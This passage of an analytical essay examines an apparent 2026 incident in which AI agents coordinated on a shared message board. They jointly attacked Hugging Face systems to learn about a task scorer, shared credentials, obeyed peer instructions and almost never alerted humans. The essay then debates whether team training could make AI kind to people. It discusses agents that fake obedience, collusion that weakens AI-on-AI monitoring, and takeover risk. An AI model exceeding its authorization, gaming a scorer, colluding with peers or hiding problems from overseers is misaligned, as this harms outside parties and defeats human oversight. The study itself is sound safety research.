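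This does not rule out a preference for copies, because agents that valued only copies might still have helped everyone if they sometimes mistook copies for outsiders. In the simple model of animals that can check for outsiders, with b = 3, c = 1 and 5% outsiders, checking is worthwhile only if the helper mistakes fewer than about one in 38 clones for outsiders. Comparing how each language model treated copies of itself and copies of the other model would be more informative, but the investigators did not report this comparison.

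Being copies may have helped the agents understand one another. Their messages were often so abbreviated that Wijk and colleagues could not see how a reader would understand them without more context, yet other agents seemed to understand them immediately. The investigators suggest that the agents had this context because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks. If so, copies would be good at coordinating whether or not they cared about each other.

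The board resembled the shared channel in which an agent helps whoever writes. Anyone who could post could use any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents responded by adopting cryptographic signatures, which let a sender prove that two messages come from the same author. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures protected against impersonators but not outsiders, because any newcomer could create a key. At least one agent also appears to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

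When agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, they mentioned helping peers much less often than learning about the scorer. The investigators had language models classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
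| **Access or credentials that others could also use** | 66 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour** | 21 |

Nobody checked these labels carefully, and an agent could want information about the scorer for its peers' sake as well as its own. Still, the labels are evidence against treating the whole attack as altruism. Joining the attack could help an agent with its own task, so it is a weaker test of concern for others than the risky experiments.

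The agents showed much less consideration for people and companies outside the board. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had asked them to do, and over 90% of those active on the board joined it anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead.

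There were a few exceptions. One agent declined to take part in the attack, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third found that it could email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed the email as unwanted contact with a real person and a form of manipulation. The agent that had asked obeyed. Loyalty to peers would not predict the veto, because it protected an outsider and may have disadvantaged the group. But the vetoing agent may have been following a rule against manipulating people, and it did not show the same restraint toward the company whose systems the group was attacking.

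### Generalisation from team training

OpenAI attributes the communication to generalisation from training with its collaboration tool. Agents learned that working with others was beneficial, and in rare cases they began to work together during training even without the tool. They left notes in shared systems, other agents found the notes, and some agents began to exchange answers to different tasks. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

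This better explains why agents look for one another than why they make sacrifices. Suppose one agent posts an answer and another uses it to pass. If each is rewarded only for its own task, training reinforces the second agent's decision to read the board, but the first agent's decision to post would on average earn no credit, or slightly negative credit if it took time. An agent might still learn to post because reading and posting are parts of one habit, so strengthening one strengthens the other.

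Training on individual scores less easily explains why some agents with identical tasks formed teams. If OpenAI compared copies working on the same task with one another, as GRPO does, an agent that helped a duplicate would have lowered its own credit. Agents should then have been most reluctant to help their duplicates. OpenAI has not said which method it used, so this is evidence only against the version of the explanation in which such copies were compared.

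Some commentators have proposed a more specific cause. They hypothesize that OpenAI trained several agents together, had each submit its own answer, and rewarded every agent with the sum of their scores. If three of five agents answered correctly, all five would receive a reward of 3. Unlike a WideSeek-R1 subagent, each agent would have an individual score, but it could raise its own reward by sacrificing that score if the other agents gained more than it lost.

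If five agents each have a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task, the expected sum of their scores is 1. If one abandons its task to test an idea, and this doubles the chances of the other four, the expected sum rises to 4 × 0.4, or 1.6. Every agent's expected reward rises by 0.6, including that of the agent that gave up its own task, so training would reinforce the decision. An agent might then behave the same way in July, although its score no longer included anyone else's, much as a songbird feeds a cuckoo chick.

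The hypothesis explains why agents would welcome company, share work that was of no use to themselves and volunteer for risky experiments. OpenAI had also used a team reward before, in Dota 2, but it has published nothing confirming that it trained this model with a summed reward. One agent withdrew and others needed persuading, which suggests that any concern they had for the group was weaker than a summed reward would teach. A mixture of individual and team training could produce this weaker concern.

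### Obedience, favours and human habits

Agents might have made sacrifices because other agents told them to. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a subagent can earn a team reward by doing what the main agent asks, without knowing how its work fits into the whole. Wijk and colleagues point out that requests on the board may have looked like such instructions. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." If obedience was the cause, sacrifices should depend on who gave the order and how firmly, and hardly at all on how much the group would gain.

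The experiments came in two waves, and obedience may explain many of the sacrifices in the second wave but not the first ones. The first wave began when one agent suggested an idea and others tried it voluntarily. Some agents also estimated the drawbacks and benefits before deciding, and the agent that had made the suggestion felt free to withdraw. In the second wave, the agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters, some of which pressured volunteers.

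The agents might have been exchanging favours, which would require less concern for others. An agent that shares its discoveries might get help in return, and when all the agents would benefit from the same breakthrough, each has a reason to keep the board in use. The investigators found a few explicit trades, including one in which an agent offered to run a process that might help another's task if the other would do the same for it. But such trades were a very small part of the activity, and repayment cannot explain help that takes effect only after the helper has stopped running. At most, a habit of returning favours might have persisted in agents that could no longer benefit from it.

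Agents could also volunteer because they expected their copies to reason as they did. An agent might keep to a policy it would have chosen before knowing whether its own task was hopeless, as in the example where a coin toss decides which copy can help. The investigators quote reasoning about peers, fairness and the collective, not about what copies would choose, but they could publish only a small selection of the agents' reasoning.

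The last possibility is that the agents learned these habits from human writing. Language models train on accounts of comradeship and self-sacrifice, and on the conversations of people who solve technical problems together. The agents congratulated one another, apologised for false alarms and called some acts altruistic. The volunteer that had delayed its experiment wrote that "continuity and fairness says go". Human text alone does not explain these habits, because o3 and Anthropic's models had also learned from it and often behaved differently. The agents could still have learned a way of cooperating from human text that team training then strengthened.

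The explanations make different predictions about agents that each have their own task and score:

| Explanation | A peer that can never repay needs help | A peer gives an order that helps nobody | The same model, before any team training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summed group reward** | Helps | Refuses | Rarely makes sacrifices |
| **Obedience to messages** | Helps if told to | Obeys | Obeys if it has learned to follow instructions |
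| **Exchange of favours** | Refuses | Refuses | Trades if it sees a gain |
| **Habits from human text** | Often helps | Usually refuses | Already makes some sacrifices |

In July these causes overlapped. Orders usually came with an argument that following them would help the group, the agents that benefited were often useful partners, and all the agents had learned from human text. Several causes could also have been at work at once, and different agents may have acted for different reasons.

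### What the investigators could not establish

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from the published report. It had also deactivated the model, so the investigators could not repeat a decision while changing the order, the recipient or what the agent gave up. They would have needed such tests to separate the explanations. An OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings and that this might explain why they accepted one another's assignments, but the investigators could not check this.

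Their evidence also came almost entirely from agents that had used the board. It omits agents that found the board and ignored it without leaving a trace, so it cannot show how common willingness to help was among all agents that had the chance.

The records were far too long to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may describe the agents' motives too charitably or overstate their teamwork. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the board. The investigators could not rule out that it misled them, although they noticed no case in which it lied.

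Researchers could test the explanations without OpenAI's research model. They could train versions of one open model with individual scores, a single team score or the sum of several agents' scores, and keep an untrained version for comparison. Each version would work on separate tasks with separate scores and a permitted message board. If only the versions trained with shared rewards gave up good chances of success, without orders, to help peers that could never repay them, the reward would be the likely cause. Mixing the versions on one board would show whether they helped everyone there or only agents like themselves.

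## Whether kindness to teammates could spread to humans

People adopt unrelated children, give money to strangers and set aside land for wild animals. Some of the feelings behind this kindness probably evolved because they helped relatives, yet many others now benefit. If training in teams leads AI agents to care about one another, their concern might spread to people in a similar way. The argument needs six premises:

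1. Kin selection is one source of human kindness.
2. It worked through feelings that cues set off, so kindness reaches adopted children, strangers and animals.
3. Training agents together exerts a similar pressure.
4. Networks respond to this pressure with a general concern for others, and not just with conventions or a calculation of the team's return.
5. Humans set off that concern.
6. The concern survives as the system reflects on its goals and gains power.

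Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who argues that niceness is unnatural, has answered a looser version of this argument, in which a young mind surrounded by other agents does well by caring about them, and caring becomes one of its goals. Supporters of this version point out that sociopaths have not replaced everyone else, because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care.

Soares accepts that kindness helped our ancestors have more children. His four propositions concern what would happen in an AI:

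| Soares's proposition | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| **Other traits could have done the work that niceness did for our ancestors** | That networks learn a general concern |
| **Human niceness depends on many details of our evolution and our brains** | That joint training is similar enough to produce it |
| **Empathy depends on quirks of how human minds work** | That networks learn concern, and that humans set it off |
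| **Niceness is likely to fall apart under reflection** | That the concern lasts |

### Kinship among the sources of kindness

Webster and colleagues (2012), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use inclusive fitness to explain why altruism persists in humans despite its costs. People still favour their relatives, a habit that Bressan and Kramer (2015), in *Human Kin Detection*, contrast with the blindfolded statue of Justice, which represents judging actions without regard to who performed them.

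Kinship may have contributed less to human kindness than other causes, however. Soares suspects that niceness was useful mainly because it made alliances and trust easier. People also copy neighbours who do well, so cooperation can spread through a community whose members share few genes. If alliances were the main cause, the comparison gives less reason to hope that AIs would be kind to humans, because an ally is useful only while it can do something in return, and a very powerful AI might need nothing from people.

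The premise is only that kinship was one of the causes of kindness, which few biologists would deny. Kinship is also the cause that best fits the hope that AI systems will be kind to humans, because a parent feeds an infant that can't repay it for years, if ever, and humans might one day depend on AI systems in a similar way.

### Feelings that reach beyond kin

Parents love their children without thinking about genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether parents would object if their children could move to silicon and leave their genomes behind. He also imagines an offer to kill you now and replace you with a being that would spread your genes as widely as possible. Hardly anyone would accept. Few men donate sperm, although a donor can have dozens of genetic children for little more than the cost of travel.

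People evolved feelings that respond to signs of kinship or need. These signs are imprecise, so a puppy can set off some of the tenderness that a baby does.

The short story "Kindness to Kin", which Soares cites, suggests a thought experiment in which members of an intelligent species sense relatedness exactly and care about others in proportion to it. They are devoted parents but feel nothing for another family's orphan. Members of a second species can't sense relatedness and respond to any infant in need.

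Suppose that 80% of the infants an adult meets are close kin (r = 1/2) and the rest are unrelated. Helping costs the adult 1 and gives the infant 3:

- The exact species helps only kin. It gains 0.5 for each relative, or 0.4 for each infant it meets.
- The second species helps every infant. Average relatedness is 0.4, so it gains 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 for each infant.

Selection would favour the second species' habit over helping nobody, and over exact sensing if that sensing lowered fitness by more than 0.2 per infant. If both species moved to cities where only 1% of infants were kin, the species with exact sensing would ignore nearly all of them. The second species would go on helping, although this would now lower its inclusive fitness by almost 1 per infant helped.

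Hamilton's rule applied to both species, but only one became kind to strangers. Kin selection alone is therefore not enough to predict whether kindness will extend beyond kin, because that also depends on how helpers recognize their kin. An AI agent that can read a reliable team label is more like the species that recognized its kin exactly and did not become kind to strangers.

Sceptics add that human kindness beyond kin is limited. People spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, and have often shown no mercy to humans outside their own group. Misread kinship cues can't fully explain the kindness that remains, because adults know that a stranger or a cow is not their child and still care a little. This makes human kindness seem more robust than a simple error, but it also means that nobody knows exactly what an AI would need to have in common with people to develop it.

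### Evolution wrote the rewards

Training favours helping when agents share a team reward, but not merely because they share weights. Joint training with a team reward can therefore exert the pressure towards helping that the argument depends on. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this pressure acts on the right part of the mind.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's view that the brain has two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts with little knowledge and learns from experience, somewhat like an artificial neural network. A steering subsystem trains it, much as a reward function trains an AI agent. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes places the innate reactions behind social behaviour and moral intuitions in the steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

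On this account, evolution produced kindness by changing the steering subsystem over many generations. Reinforcement learning among other agents changes what the network learns but not the reward function its designers wrote. Byrnes argues that an intrinsic drive towards kindness has to be in that reward function, and that the presence of other agents won't put it there. For example, people learn to use and repair pocket calculators without coming to love them, and brewers and yeast benefit each other for years without either doing anything that looks like kindness beyond its own interest.

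Byrnes also gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that training it among other agents would not make it kind. One critic replied that nobody should expect Go to produce kindness, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the players had compatible goals, the critic argued, the program would learn to pursue its own goal in ways that let others achieve theirs. Byrnes answered that the program would learn to predict the others' moves but would have no reason to accommodate their wishes unless they could take revenge.

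Byrnes's objection is strongest when each agent receives only its own reward. A team reward puts teammates' results into the reward function, which is where he says concern for others has to begin. But the reward is for the teammates' points, and an agent could value those points without valuing anything else about a teammate, such as its safety or its wishes. Such a drive would not benefit a person whose goals earn the team no points.

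Byrnes considers two other routes to kindness. One is an evolution-like search, which could find a reward function that contains social instincts, much as natural selection did. He thinks developers are unlikely to pay for such a search when they can write reward functions themselves, and that relying on it would be a bad idea. He offers no opinion on the other route, imitating human text, because he studies systems that learn more like brains do. His doubts therefore apply less directly to language models.

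In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving human family wouldn't make up for missing drives either. He would rather work out how human social instincts operate and then decide deliberately what to build. His revision of the series, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), makes reward function design a research priority alongside that work.

### Competition and domestication

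Training agents together can also teach them to deceive. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discusses several claims about this in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), though he does not endorse all of them as stated. Interaction among humans probably drove the evolution of intelligence, because rivals kept posing challenges of about the right difficulty and cooperation made language useful. But competition may also have produced deception, manipulation and hunger for power. An AI trained only to answer questions might be safer because it would not have competed with rivals.

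One reader replied to Ngo that honesty also evolved among interacting humans, so training AIs with other agents might encourage it. A second reader thought the pressure towards honesty came from benefits to the group or to relatives, and quoted Haldane's passage about jumping into a river. No such pressure would act on an AI's dealings with people. The first reader then asked whether AIs trained together might evolve to be honest with one another but not with humans.

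Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has a more general reason to expect selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine?*, he argues that AI systems in a competitive economy will vary, succeed to different degrees and pass on their features, so natural selection will act on them. Kinship and reciprocity make altruism advantageous among animals, but Hendrycks thinks neither is likely to do so for AIs far more capable than people.

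*AI and Evolution* objects that groups of altruists can outcompete groups of selfish agents, even though a selfish agent beats the altruists it deals with directly. Team training can create that kind of competition by comparing whole teams' results. The competition would still favour concern for the team, but not for anyone outside it.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders control which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones, and developers can likewise keep the systems that treat people well. Developers could lose this control if AIs began to reproduce without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such "feral" AIs would be very dangerous. The comparison offers a reason for hope that doesn't depend on kinship, because developers can select directly for kindness to humans instead of waiting for it to spread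 from teammates.

### Concern, convention or calculation

An agent trained on a team reward can do well in at least three ways. It can follow conventions that worked in training, calculate what will raise the team's return, or care about the other agents. All three can earn the same reward in training. But when the agent meets a person whose welfare doesn't affect the team's return, it has a reason to help only if it cares about other agents and that concern extends to people.

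Soares's first proposition makes this premise doubtful. Partly adopting others' goals is only one way to become a good ally. An agent could also build a track record of honesty, make its reasoning easy for others to inspect, or merge completely with a potential ally. Humans can hardly do the last two, but software might be able to.

Soares's second proposition is that even an agent that does adopt others' goals could differ from people in many ways. The agent needs answers to questions such as how much weight to give those goals, how long to be patient, and which kinds of cheating should end its patience. Human answers reflect a particular evolutionary history. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a science fiction novella that Soares also cites, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines aliens called the Super Happy People, who care about human suffering but are a threat to people because they want to end it by fundamentally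 altering human minds.

Training might also turn some other useful habit into a goal. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo predicts that designers won't directly reward the most interesting behaviour of agents trained together. Agents rewarded for gathering food might learn to communicate and form coalitions because doing so helps them get food. Ngo expects the strongest motives to be those that were useful in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions. An agent that values its coalition can be very kind to the members without caring about outsiders.

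A little more training may not remove such motives. Ngo imagines developers training a resource-gathering agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. The agent could give up its old goal, or work out that pretending to obey would bring it more resources later. Ngo thinks pretending is more likely because it takes only one more inference, while giving up the goal means undoing a very long period of reinforcement.

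Ngo's remedy is to put human instructions into the training environment early and make them conflict often with what the agents already want. A reader objected that agents might still obey only to get resources. Ngo shared this concern but hoped that timing would matter. He compared starting the new training 20% of the way through with starting it 99% of the way through, when the agents' motives have had much longer to become fixed.

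### Copying the bird instead of its evolution

Supporters of shard theory give a different answer to Soares. They hold that people's values form during life, as experience and reward reinforce particular patterns of thought. Evolution shaped this learning process, which fairly reliably produces people who are nice to one another. Researchers can study this process without repeating the evolution behind it, just as the Wright brothers studied birds without breeding new ones.

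Some evidence suggests that the process that produces kindness in humans is robust. Blind people miss every reward that depends on sight, including any response to seeing a smiling face, yet they don't seem to care less about others. If kindness needed one precise set of inputs, losing so many of them should weaken it more than it seems to.

Shard theorists also argue that human kindness could be improved without much effort. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so choosing the nicest of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits. A pessimist in the same discussion suggested that only one person in a billion might be kind enough to trust with great power over weaker beings. Even then, finding that person would take about 30 bits, and training applies far more selection than that. But the calculation starts from people, who already have the learning process in question, and it assumes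 that someone can distinguish kindness from a convincing display of it.

A reviewer of much of the work on shard theory agreed with Soares that recreating the selection pressures behind human niceness looks "doomed", because the process could have too many other outcomes. Shard theory therefore offers little support for the idea that teamwork will make agents kind. It offers a research programme instead, which could succeed even if the analogy with kinship fails.

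A language model that already has the concept of caring about others from human writing might learn concern more easily than an agent that starts from random weights. But team training could also strengthen other patterns from the same writing, such as loyalty to a gang.

### Whether humans would count

Soares suggests that people model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI may have nothing closely resembling human pain, and its model of a person may have little in common with its model of itself. It could then understand people very well without feeling anything on their behalf.

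The same reasoning makes empathy for copies more likely than empathy for people. An agent can model a copy accurately by using itself as the model. If empathy arises from overlap between how an agent models itself and how it models others, the agent would feel it for its copies first and might never feel it for humans.

Language models use a single network to predict human writing and to produce their own, so their models of people and of themselves may overlap more than Soares expects. Researchers could test this by looking for internal patterns that respond to harm to the model's own goals, then checking whether harm to a copy and harm to a person activate the same patterns. Overlap would show that the model represents these cases similarly, but not that it cares about the copy or the person.

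Some researchers think a powerful AI might spare people even if it cared about them very little, provided that doing so used almost none of its resources. They estimate that humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want, and they see no good reason to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

Soares doubts that people are kind even in this sense. He thinks that humans given the chance to help a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. An AI could also satisfy a weak creature's preferences in many different ways. An AI trying to give a baby what it wants would have to decide whether the baby should grow up, and it might make a choice that no parent would accept. On this view, an AI that cared slightly about people, but in the wrong way, could leave them no better off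 than one that did not care at all.

His opponents reply that the many causes of human kindness are a reason for hope. If features such as trading favours, living among allies and modelling others by empathy each add some kindness, a different mind needs only a few of them, or others that nobody has listed. It could then be kind without the full human combination, which sceptics think an AI is unlikely to have. Developers also train AI systems to please people and to imitate kind ones, whereas human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

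One proposal is to train agents alongside beings that can never repay help, such as simulated animals, because agents that have learned to cooperate only with useful partners might abandon people once people stopped being useful. But the designers would have to reward agents for caring for these beings, or the agents would learn to ignore them.

### Reflection and power

An AI's concern for humans might not last. Soares expects a capable AI to notice conflicts among its goals and resolve them, and small differences in how it does so could lead to very different results. If its niceness applied only when a smiling person was in front of its camera, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending the same care to distant people or by dropping the care altogether. It might also abandon niceness after deciding that game theory achieves everything its niceness used to achieve.

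As the reviewer of shard theory pointed out, an agent that already values altruism has a reason to avoid changes that would remove that value, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed their love for their child. This protects only values that the agent endorses when it begins to reflect. Ensuring that a particular value is among them is still an open problem.

Humans are an imperfect precedent. Evolution shaped our feelings long before we could calculate our genetic interests, and it has had little time to change them since. By contrast, developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. A clever system may lose its kindness if being kind lowers its reward, but more training need not weaken that kindness if it raises the reward or doesn't affect it.

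Competition among AIs could also wear concern away. Suppose two AI systems keep doubling their resources, and one gives a fixed share to people before each doubling:

| Share given to people | Resources after 100 doublings, compared with a rival that gives nothing |
|---|---|
| **1%** | 37% |
| **One millionth** | 99.99% |

Competition would therefore do little to remove very slight kindness. But kindness may require the largest sacrifice at the start, while an AI has only the Earth's resources. The land and energy that keep people alive are then a large share of what it could use, so an AI that planned to be generous later might still take that land and energy.

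For the hopeful side, the most important premise is that feelings that evolved for kin now extend to others, because human kindness is the only known case of the spread they hope for. For the sceptics, it is the premise that networks learn a general concern. Soares's propositions about other useful traits and about empathy, along with Byrnes's argument about rewards, count against this premise. If it is false, networks have no general concern that humans could trigger or that reflection could preserve.

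People who agree about human evolution could still reach very different estimates. Someone who is certain of the first two premises and gives each of the other four a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion about a 6% chance. At 80% each, the result is 41%. These figures cover only kindness that comes from teamwork, and AI could also become kind by imitating people or through deliberate design.

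### Loyalty that leaves people out

If agents really care about their teammates but that concern doesn't extend to humans, people could be worse off than if the agents had stayed selfish. Webster and colleagues treat altruism and aggression as two aspects of the same phenomenon, and ants that work for their nestmates also attack other colonies. Even without hostility, agents can harm people by ignoring their losses.

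Suppose an action exposes an agent to a penalty worth 1, gives each of 1,000 copies a gain of 0.01, and costs people 20:

| What the agent values | Total change | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|
| **Only itself** | −1 | No |
| **Itself and its copies** | −1 + 10 = +9 | Yes |
| **Itself, its copies and people** | −1 + 10 − 20 = −11 | No |

The selfish agent is safer here than the loyal one because the threat of a penalty deters it. If an agent's kindness extends only to its copies, the threat no longer works. The loyal agent would refuse only if it gave people more than 0.45 of the weight it gives its copies. A tiny concern for people might lead a powerful AI to spare them when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, but it would not change this decision.

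Loyalty between agents would also weaken the common safeguard of having one AI system check another's work. A selfish monitor reports misconduct if it is rewarded for doing so, but a monitor that cares about the other agent may stay silent despite the reward. In July 2026, agents not assigned to monitor one another raised problems on their shared message board instead of with people.

Ngo argues that developers who trust one AI system should not assume that 1,000 copies working together are safe. He notes that, from a chimpanzee's point of view, no single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of humans learning from one another were. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly concludes that safety properties often do not carry over from individual agents to groups.

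Agents that don't care about one another also pose risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Loyal agents would be less likely to fight or carry out threats against one another, which would benefit people caught between them. But loyalty would also make collusion easier, because each agent could rely on the others to keep an agreement even when they would gain by breaking it.
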